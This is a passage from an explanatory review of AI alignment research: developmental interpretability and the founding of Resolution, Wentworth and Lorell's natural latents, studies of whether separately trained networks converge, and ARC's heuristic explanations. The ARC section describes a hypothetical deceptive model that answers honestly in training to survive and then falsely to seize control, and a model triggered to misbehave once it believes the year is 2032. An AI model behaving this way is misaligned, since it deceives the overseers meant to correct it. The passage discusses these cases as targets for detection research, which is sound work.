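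The bracket experiment is a small version of that problem, since the two rules agree on all the training data. But Wang and Murfet already had networks that followed each rule, and could tell them apart by testing them on the sequences missing from that data. A developer worried about deception might have no known example of a deceptive model and no test that exposes one.

The founders originally hoped to detect a dangerous capability or value as it formed and then intervene. In these experiments, researchers found stages and circuits in harmless networks, usually by drawing on earlier knowledge of what was there. The more recent hope is to choose data that makes a good structure form. So far, Wang and Murfet have changed the data only before training. They plan to develop a version that adjusts the data during training, which would bring the program closer to its original aim.

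### The founding of Resolution

In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, which they first called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads Resolution's research. The other founders are Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to rely heavily on AI to speed up the research.

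SLT is now one part of a larger portfolio that includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, one such method, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a judge decide. The founders also listed heuristic arguments (ARC's field), game theory, and the study of the personas that language models adopt. Each area would have its own research director with considerable freedom and would combine theory with experiments.

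The founders expect these areas to fill gaps in one another. SLT might show when and how to intervene in training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight might supply. Conversely, a proof that debate has a safe outcome is useless if training never reaches that outcome, just as training in the toy model never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training and to move actual practice closer to those assumptions, but it does not expect to prove that neural networks are safe.

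The launch statement describes Timaeus's agenda as one of the few to connect pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of weights. It also says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". This includes Timaeus, whose experiments on choosing data used networks about a million times smaller than the largest models. The founders thought closing this gap within two or three years would be immensely difficult, especially for small organisations, and wrote that all their own bets could fail.

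## Natural abstractions and their authors' own tests

Researchers in shard theory and developmental interpretability were running experiments within about a year of starting. Wentworth has said since 2021 that only experiments can settle the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Wentworth and Lorell's work is still mostly theory.

### The hypothesis and the plan it serves

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth claimed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, for example, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle. Wentworth therefore expects people and other minds to converge on these summaries as their concepts.

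Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time nobody can predict where a given molecule will be. Only a few facts stay useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on them.

In a series of posts called *The Plan*, Wentworth has described how researchers could use such concepts. According to the 2023 version, they should first understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret networks reliably. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and "retarget the search". This step assumes that a capable AI has a general process that searches for ways to achieve whatever goal it has, so developers could replace the goal and keep the rest.

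The alignment target was originally human values. By the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth thought that a willingness to accept correction, or to do what the user means, might also work as a target. Experiments would have to show which of these an AI can naturally express in its own concepts. The change did not affect Wentworth's daily work, because every version of the plan requires understanding abstraction.

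### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a latent Λ as natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
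- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. A thermometer gives the same reading in any region, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in a distant one.

Now suppose the two parts are the first 500 and last 500 of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the share of heads in 500 flips will typically differ from 0.6 by √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 0.02, so either half recovers the bias about that closely. The first half is a good guide to the second, but only for someone who doesn't already know the bias, because the bias is all the two halves have in common.

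Other summaries of the same flips fail one of the conditions.

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether most flips were heads | No | Approximately |
| A full record of the first 500 flips | Yes | No |

If we know only that most flips were heads, the bias could be 0.55 or 0.95, so the first half of the flips still helps to predict the second. A full record of the first half contains all the information in that half, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second half.

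A single coin flip reveals very little about the coin's bias, so redundancy fails if each flip counts as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts, which gives much better approximations.

### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

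To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent. Alice can calculate her latent from either one alone and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's must be too, which means that hers is a function of his.

For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself, such as the full record of the first 500 flips, as his latent because it satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

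The theorem would rarely apply in this exact form, because it needs a quantity that is always equal in both parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip). If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits, and each part determines Alice's latent to within ε₂ bits, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits, so small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in translation.

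The same bound applies to any quantity that each part reveals, even if it isn't a full natural latent. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The second batch nearly always reveals the first batch's majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, a range that covers about 6% of the possible biases. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

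The theorem doesn't show that any real mind will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument for that. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. It contains everything that both parts reveal, so it should also suit a system that can't rely on any single input. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts.

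### Experiments planned and experiments run

Wentworth's 2021 project aimed to test the hypothesis directly. In one set of experiments, Wentworth would simulate a realistic system in detail and calculate which information survives at a distance. The hypothesis predicts that this information fits into a short summary that people would recognise. In another set, Wentworth would train networks in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the networks. The results would suggest theorems, which would suggest further experiments. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could find the abstractions in any environment. If it found none that people recognised in the real world, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

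The calculations turned out to be the main obstacle. To describe how one piece of a chair depends on another, a computer would in principle have to consider every combination of states of many small patches of wood. If each of 100 patches can be in ten states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and he hoped to extend it to other systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions.

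This approach had failed by the project's September 2021 progress update. Chaos determines which information disappears, but nobody can recognise chaos from a small region because it depends on how the whole system moves. Wentworth temporarily gave up on quick experiments and returned to "glacially slow theorizing" (the update's phrase).

One result was the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Information can be lost but not gained as it passes from one layer of a system to the next, so in the long run each piece is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. If each player mishears a yes-or-no message one time in ten, the message is right only 50.6% of the time after 20 whispers. Information survives only in quantities that stay exactly equal from one part to another, such as the energy of an isolated gas. A computer can look for such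 quantities by solving equations, which is much easier than the original calculation.

Wentworth now felt very close to having a program that could take in a simulation and output its natural abstractions. The update listed empirical tests last among its next steps. When a reader asked about planned experiments, Wentworth replied that writing the code would take much less time than the theory.

The first version of *The Plan*, published in December 2021, describes engineering as one of the main drivers of science, citing the failed attempts to build amplifiers that led to the first good understanding of semiconductors. Wentworth wanted to build things in order to understand concepts like abstraction. Repeatedly improving today's systems on some measure of alignment seemed to him as hopeless as trying to reach the moon by increasing the range of gliders.

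Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulations by the middle of 2022, but the 2022 update says this "basically didn't happen". Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. It seems a good place to look for abstractions because people who watch it soon pick out moving objects that aren't in the rules. Wentworth also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, and reported that this "worked quite well".

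The update gives no further details of either experiment. In the discussion under the 2022 update, a reader asked which abstractions Wentworth had been looking for and how the calculations had worked or failed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much either result bears on the hypothesis. The algorithm may have caused the failure in the Game of Life, a problem Filan had raised about searches inside neural networks. A success in one image network doesn't show that other networks, or people, use the same abstractions.

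### Why the work stayed theoretical

Wentworth wrote in 2022 that the two experiments were enough for the moment. An experiment takes a couple of weeks at most, while a piece of theory takes far longer to develop, so theory fills most of the time. Conferences and teaching had also taken up much of the year. Wentworth acknowledged that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference from expectations was still too small to worry about.

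The program is also small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject, including people outside Wentworth and Lorell's project.

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. The 2025 update to *The Plan* defends theory more generally, arguing that engineers usually succeed in fields where people already understand the foundations, because trial and error works only if a theory has narrowed down what to try. In the meantime, ordinary physical systems can provide feedback, since anyone can check whether the mathematics correctly describes a gas or an electronic circuit.

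The prospect of short timelines has not changed this view. In late 2022 Wentworth gave a 20–30% chance to timelines of about five years. The 2025 update says that if time is short, researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI. But people would still need to understand enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense, so Wentworth and Lorell intend to keep working on the foundations until very late.

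The 2025 update describes an approach in which researchers would start by training a network on images or video of real physical systems and working out how it represents them. They would then repeat this with other designs and other data, and look for what the networks have in common. Wentworth and Lorell hope to discover how networks represent the structure of their environment without first knowing that structure. They think singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably necessary.

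This resembles the network experiments that Wentworth announced in 2021, although the original idea was to start from simulated worlds with known abstractions. The update calls this route "much more wide open" than studying physical systems. Other groups have compared the concepts that separately trained networks learn.

### Criticism of the method

The most thorough review, *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, March 2023), gave the first full formal proofs of the Telephone Theorem and one other result, both of which Wentworth had published in sketch form about a year and a half earlier. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought abstraction was important and were glad that someone was working on it, but they worried that there had been no major experiment nearly two years after the project's announcement, even though the theory was supposed to make experiments possible. Interpretability researchers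 were already learning whether different networks have similar concepts without using the theory.

Wentworth replied that the aim was to find the right answers quickly, and that building a case to convince others could wait. Experiments were worth running when they served that aim, and Wentworth mentioned simple checks from the previous summer on networks trained on handwritten digits. Wentworth added that a rough version of the hypothesis already had plenty of support, but that it was hard to know whether experiments on the unsettled details measured the right thing.

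This is a reasonable way to choose one's own next step. But an experiment that nobody else can examine can't do much to persuade other researchers, and Wentworth had presented the hypothesis as something for the whole field to build on.

The reviewers also found gaps in the theory, including that information theory doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. A well-encrypted message keeps all its information, but someone without the key can't read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's even though no computer could carry out the translation. Wentworth agreed and was already working on this problem. The 2025 theorem still has this gap, and the 2025 update lists which representations are natural as one of the main unsolved problems.

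Chan and colleagues also objected that the definitions depend on how someone divides the system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room. If the variables are the particles' positions, each reveals which side they are on. If the variables are instead the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant. Wentworth answered that physical influence travels locally, so the world has a preferred division into neighbouring regions. The reviewers remained doubtful, because physicists often find descriptions like the centre of mass reasonable.

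Another problem was that the early theorems applied only at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but no trace of it remains in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too, and later said that the finite case was harder than expected. The error bounds in the 2025 paper are at least a partial answer, since they apply to finite systems like Carol's 2,000 flips.

Wentworth also withdrew a claim that one part of the hypothesis was "basically proven". The theorems hadn't shown that the summaries were short, which was the point at issue.

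Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, published a review later the same month. Soares had simplified one of Wentworth's technical claims and found a problem with it. According to Soares, explaining the problem took several attempts, but Wentworth accepted it during the conversation. Soares suspected that Wentworth's other technical claims about natural abstractions had similar problems, but hadn't checked them as carefully.

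A reader of the 2025 update made a broader complaint, borrowed from Francis Bacon. Bacon criticised philosophers who leapt from a few observations to the most general principles, and recommended working up gradually through intermediate ones. The reader thought Wentworth and Lorell had made the same leap, and that the resulting theory was too simple to be very useful. For example, it seemed to treat a particular object, such as one tree, in the same way as a general concept, such as "tree". The reader suggested studying individual words in detail first, but admitted not having followed the work closely since summer 2024.

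In the 2022 discussion, Wentworth described the meaning of a word as a cluster of similar things, and the natural abstraction as the numbers that summarise the cluster, such as its average and spread. Two large samples of trees would give about the same summary, just as two halves of the coin flips give about the same bias. A particular tree could also be a natural abstraction over its own parts, or over different moments in its life. This shows that one definition can cover both concepts and individual objects, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection that the two differ in important ways the definition leaves out.

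A second reader compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy. A strong economy depends on many separate ideas, and a mind's ability to form concepts may too. The update describes natural latents as a first "foothold", which is a more modest claim than this criticism implies. For instance, they may identify which variables belong in a high-level law but provide little information about the law itself.

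Readers also questioned whether the plan would work even with a complete theory of abstraction. One doubted that an AI with a very different kind of mind would have concepts like love and humour. Another argued that a mind's values are spread across its habits, drives and principles, so there may be no single goal for developers to replace. For example, someone might try to edit the brain of a person stranded on an island so that they spend much of the next 50 years on one mathematics problem. To solve it, the person would have to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing, and sooner or later they would ask why they were working on that problem.

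Another commenter replied that people can make good plans for goals they don't hold, as when they imagine being someone else. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves, at least for short periods. The critic agreed that an edit might work for ten minutes. After several hours of looking for a way to make it last, the critic was slightly more optimistic but still hadn't found one.

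## Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

Most experiments relevant to natural abstractions were run by people who weren't testing Wentworth's theory. Wentworth and Lorell begin their 2025 paper by citing some of this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge on the same internal representations. They add that networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Babies can also learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have the concept and only need its name.

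Three claims are easy to confuse here: that separately trained networks resemble one another, that the concepts they share are human concepts, and, most specifically, that the shared concepts are natural latents, meaning they satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions. Two networks could share concepts that no person has, and a concept shared by people and networks might not be a natural latent.

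### Comparing nearest neighbours

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the tenth number in one network doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

Suppose two networks process six pictures. Network A groups them by kind, while network B is also sensitive to colour. For each picture, we find the two others with the most similar activations.

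| Picture | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | Pear, lemon | Pear, bus | 1 |
| Green pear | Apple, lemon | Apple, lemon | 2 |
| Yellow lemon | Apple, pear | Pear, taxi | 1 |
| Red bus | Tractor, taxi | Taxi, apple | 1 |
| Green tractor | Bus, taxi | Bus, taxi | 2 |
| Yellow taxi | Bus, tractor | Bus, lemon | 1 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so their similarity score is 0.67. But even two unrelated networks would score 0.4 on average here. The general formula for that average is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of pictures and k is the number of neighbours for each.

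### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The paper first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. It counted two models as more similar the more they agreed on which ten other photographs were closest to each one. Models that could solve more of 19 standard vision tasks were more similar to one another.

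They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even when the vision models had never trained on text.

The highest score was only 0.16, so the best-matched pair shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated sets of activations would score about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues reported the best match among many pairs of layers, which raises the score that chance can produce. They left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. More detailed captions raised the scores, so the scores are probably low partly because captions omit information.

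Their theoretical argument concerns networks that learn which things tend to occur together. In an idealised version, the similarity that such a network gives to a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of meeting both close together. If apples and orchards occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. A network that sees pictures and a network that reads words should arrive at the same figure, provided that neither pictures nor words lose any information about the world. Real pictures and captions do lose information. As the paper concedes, no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

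The result also depends on the measure. The team started with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, however far apart, and found only a very weak trend. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Translating between text models

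If two networks organise texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations without paired examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text encoders, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a translator on embeddings of a million passages from one encoder and a different million from another, so the training data never included the same passage in both forms.

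The translator maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. The loss also penalizes the translator if translating an embedding there and back changes it, or if the embeddings of similar passages become less similar. When the team removed either penalty, the translator no longer found any correct matches.

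A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Between 82% and 100% of translations were correct, depending on the pair of encoders. In 6 of the 20 pairings, both encoders descended from the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 pairings are better evidence, because their embeddings essentially never matched without translation, but 82% to 100% of the translations were still correct.

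The method worked less well further from its training data. On medical records, accuracy for those 14 pairings fell to between 1% and 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

This is stronger evidence of resemblance than a similarity score, because the translator learned the match from the overall arrangement of the embeddings. But the encoders are closely related, since all are transformers trained on human text to place passages with similar meanings near one another.

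### Similarity that comes from size or design

The most serious correction to the Platonic hypothesis is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. With about a thousand pictures and several thousand activations for each, unrelated representations get a high CKA score by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among them will be higher by chance.

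To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and recalculated the whole score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times and found the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is 0.17.

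They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models like those in the original study. The correlation between CKA scores and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed at about 0.85. A comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly agree on which things are close together but not on how far apart things are. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

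*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike. Models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' internal representations are, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper suggests that language models register their input in the same way, because of the statistics of language and their common design, but reason about it differently.

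This result shows that a high score alone is not evidence that two networks learned the same concepts. It doesn't rule out that training teaches networks something in common, because random networks may simply pass on similarities already present in the text, and training could replace these with fewer but more meaningful ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the inputs. Researchers still don't agree on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

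### When should convergence occur?

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies when systems that behave alike must also have a similar internal structure. A transducer is a machine that receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new hidden state. One example, which needs only two hidden states, alternates between outputting 0 and 1, and pauses for a step when told to stay. A machine with four states can behave identically, but merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine, so the two machines share that structure.

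This doesn't work in general, because Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations that don't match even approximately. The results are better for linear transducers, whose states lie in a vector space, and for predictive ones, in which the current state, action and output determine the next state. If two such machines behave almost identically and have no unnecessary states, under fairly mild conditions both map onto a common machine with a small error.

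The natural latents theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it isn't robust when two agents' predictions agree only approximately. Separately trained networks never agree exactly. Cifuentes's result applies to networks only if they contain transducers of the right kind. Earlier experiments found partial evidence of predictive transducers, but none had found linear ones.

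A second line of theory concerns what determines how a network represents a concept. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) considered networks whose inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the activations for a red circle from those for a red square gives one direction for "square", and doing the same with blue shapes gives another. If a network has a single concept of squareness, the two directions should be the same.

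For a two-layer linear network, they proved that the cosine of the angle between the directions ends up at

(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r = √(νₓν_y).

Here νₓ measures how strongly shape and colour are entangled in the inputs, compared with the effect of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the desired outputs. If νₓ is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, then r is 0.2 and the cosine is 0.67. This final value depends on the data and not on the starting weights, which favours convergence between separately trained networks. However, the network's design also matters. Deeper networks end up with more consistent directions, and networks with ReLU units depend more on the inputs and less on the desired outputs. The theory describes one network at a time and doesn't establish that two networks would have the same concepts.

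### Are the shared concepts human ones?

Some networks organise things as people do. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability research company Goodfire, cites many studies in which language models' representations of numbers, days of the week and months reflect the structure of what they represent.

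Networks can also be compared with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks approach the same ideal representation, models should match brain activity more closely when they are larger, trained on more tasks or trained on several kinds of data.

But agreement on ordinary examples can be superficial. The 2026 forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that recognise apples about as well as people do, but will confidently label an apple a toaster after a change to the picture that people barely notice. When Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give the same answer at several resolutions, the changes needed to fool them became ones that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for instance, the changes added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud into snow. The human-like concept depended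 on a feature of the training setup as well as on the pictures.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this point, warning that proponents of the Platonic hypothesis may be mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. If an activation is high for both apples and certain patterns of noise, it isn't obvious that it represents apples.

Human data may also explain much of the resemblance, since language models learn from text that people wrote and vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take. The forum post therefore separates convergence among similar learners from the stronger idea that the world itself leads learners of any kind to certain concepts. It compares the first to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast. Squid also live in the sea, but they have no backbone and look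 quite different. Aliens would probably share our arithmetic and our idea of a solid object, but they might need to study Earth to learn the concepts of a chair or a promise.

One commenter replied that the pressures behind natural abstractions are nearly universal, since any mind has to predict well with limited time and memory. On this view, if agents converge only when they share further pressures, their convergence is not evidence for the interesting form of the hypothesis. Almost all the networks in these experiments share such further pressures.

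### Has anyone tested for natural latents?

None of the similarity scores can test whether shared concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents have natural latents over the same parts of the world, each latent can be calculated from the other. The proof doesn't require values that are close together in one latent to be close together in the other. For example, one network might store temperature on a rising scale, while another stores an arbitrary code for each degree. Each version could be converted into the other, but 20° and 21° would be close together only in the first. A low score is therefore weak evidence against natural latents, and a high score is weak evidence for them because two networks can agree on a variable that fails both conditions for a natural latent.

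Translation between text encoders is closer to what the theorem is about. But Jha and colleagues didn't divide the passages into parts, so their results don't show whether the shared information can be recovered from each part, or whether the parts are independent once that information is known.

A direct test would have to check both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which someone could work out from any of several small patches of a photograph. A researcher could look for a variable inside a network that tracks the colour, then check whether each patch alone determines it and whether one patch still helps to predict another when the colour is known. One patch probably would still help, because the patches also share the same lighting, so colour alone would not be a natural latent.

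The closest thing to such a test seems to be Wentworth's own experiment on networks that generate images, partly described in a forum discussion. Wentworth calculated how each part of an image would respond to small changes in the network's input. Distant parts of the image depended strongly on the same few directions in the input and were otherwise close to independent. These two results roughly correspond to redundancy and mediation. When two separately trained networks produced nearly the same image, the ways it could vary were also roughly the same in both.

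Wentworth described this as rough heuristic testing and said it didn't test predictions carefully derived from the theory. It covered only small changes and concerned the images more than the networks' internal workings. No published experiment appears to measure both conditions for a concept inside a trained network, and the 2025 paper on natural latents contains no network experiments.

### Concepts that involve values

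In a forum discussion, Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but was less certain that human values themselves are. The evidence above is mostly about apples, colours and months, whereas an alignment target would need concepts such as kindness or harm.

A reader of the 2025 update to *The Plan* argued that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be exceptions to convergence. They may be natural concepts for people because of how human minds work, and a mind with another architecture would have less use for them. The reader was also concerned that the way people decide what to value, as they learn and reflect, may depend on the human mind. An AI could agree with people about every familiar case and then extend the concept differently to new ones. Developers could aim instead for whatever people would want after long reflection,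 but the reader doubted that an AI would form that concept without being taught it, or that anyone would know how to make it the AI's goal.

One reply is that a network trained to predict human writing has to model love and humour, whatever its architecture, because they affect what people write. Having a concept also doesn't require sharing the motive behind it. A commenter on the convergent abstraction post noted that people understand complete selfishness and complete altruism, although nobody is entirely either. These points make it more plausible that an AI would have the concepts, but don't show how accurate they would be.

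Accuracy matters because, under Wentworth's plan, a powerful search would look for whatever best satisfies the concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of goodness. If that concept only partly overlaps with the human one, strong optimisation could find cases where the two differ, as it does with the apple and the toaster.

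The theory of natural latents also has an internal difficulty. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader observed that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. For example, it may be impossible to tell from any recording of what a friend says and does whether their affection is sincere. Sincerity would then fail the redundancy condition over those recordings, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that an AI's concepts include it.

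## Heuristic explanations and the estimation of rare outputs in language models

ARC's founding problem, eliciting latent knowledge, also concerns facts that sensors can't determine. In ARC's version of the security camera example, a model predicts camera footage of a diamond in a vault. ARC considered many ways to elicit such a model's latent knowledge and later dropped most of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes examining why the model predicts a diamond. Researchers would collect cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras and explain the model's predictions in terms of its weights. For each new case, a computer would check whether the same explanation applies. For example, the footage might normally show a diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two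 frames, the footage looks the same, but the atoms have changed and the normal explanation fails.

ARC didn't expect anyone to find proofs about the weights of complicated models, so it turned to unproved arguments it calls heuristic explanations.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already use arguments like this. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base them on a simple rule. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how they relate, we multiply them as if the events were independent. Anyone can overturn this default by pointing out a connection between the events.

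The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200.

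Then someone points out that if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has a smaller, opposite effect. A prime above 3 isn't divisible by 3, so the chance that x + 2 isn't either falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and we multiply the estimate by 3/4. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes, the estimate is about 32% higher than at the start, or roughly 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from using 1/ln N for every number, even though smaller numbers are more often prime.

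Noticing a new connection can also invalidate an estimate. The same reasoning predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by one. If N has no limit, it assigns a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to build a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would always give an answer and revise it as arguments came in, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it has a complete proof. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no program that had them all. They also expected valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse.

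The plan requires that good explanations exist. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a follow-up from ARC, describes a no-coincidence principle, which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. A network with fixed weights is such an expression. The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing.

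### Two uses for an explanation

ARC calls the check on the diamond "mechanistic anomaly detection." Ordinary anomaly detectors look for unusual inputs, while ARC's would look for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs seem normal. A deceptive model might answer honestly in training to ensure its survival, then answer falsely when that would help it take control. Both answers might look fine to a person, but ARC hopes to detect that the model produced them for different reasons.

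An explanation might also help researchers estimate how likely a model is to do something disastrous that it has never done in testing, which ARC calls low probability estimation. Developers who run a model a million times would probably never see a failure with a probability of one in a billion. But a popular model may receive billions of requests, and an attacker or a change in circumstances could make the failure far more common.

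In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch this by ordinary testing, developers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032. With a good estimation method, they could instead fill in details such as the president's name at random. The method might find three neurons that each check one detail, and calculate how often all three would fire together. If each fires on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, all three fire on one input in a billion. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability without finding a document that triggers the bad behaviour.

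### The rare-outputs experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of making such estimates on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They used a harmless event as a stand-in for a catastrophe: a particular token, such as "tree", being the model's most likely next token.

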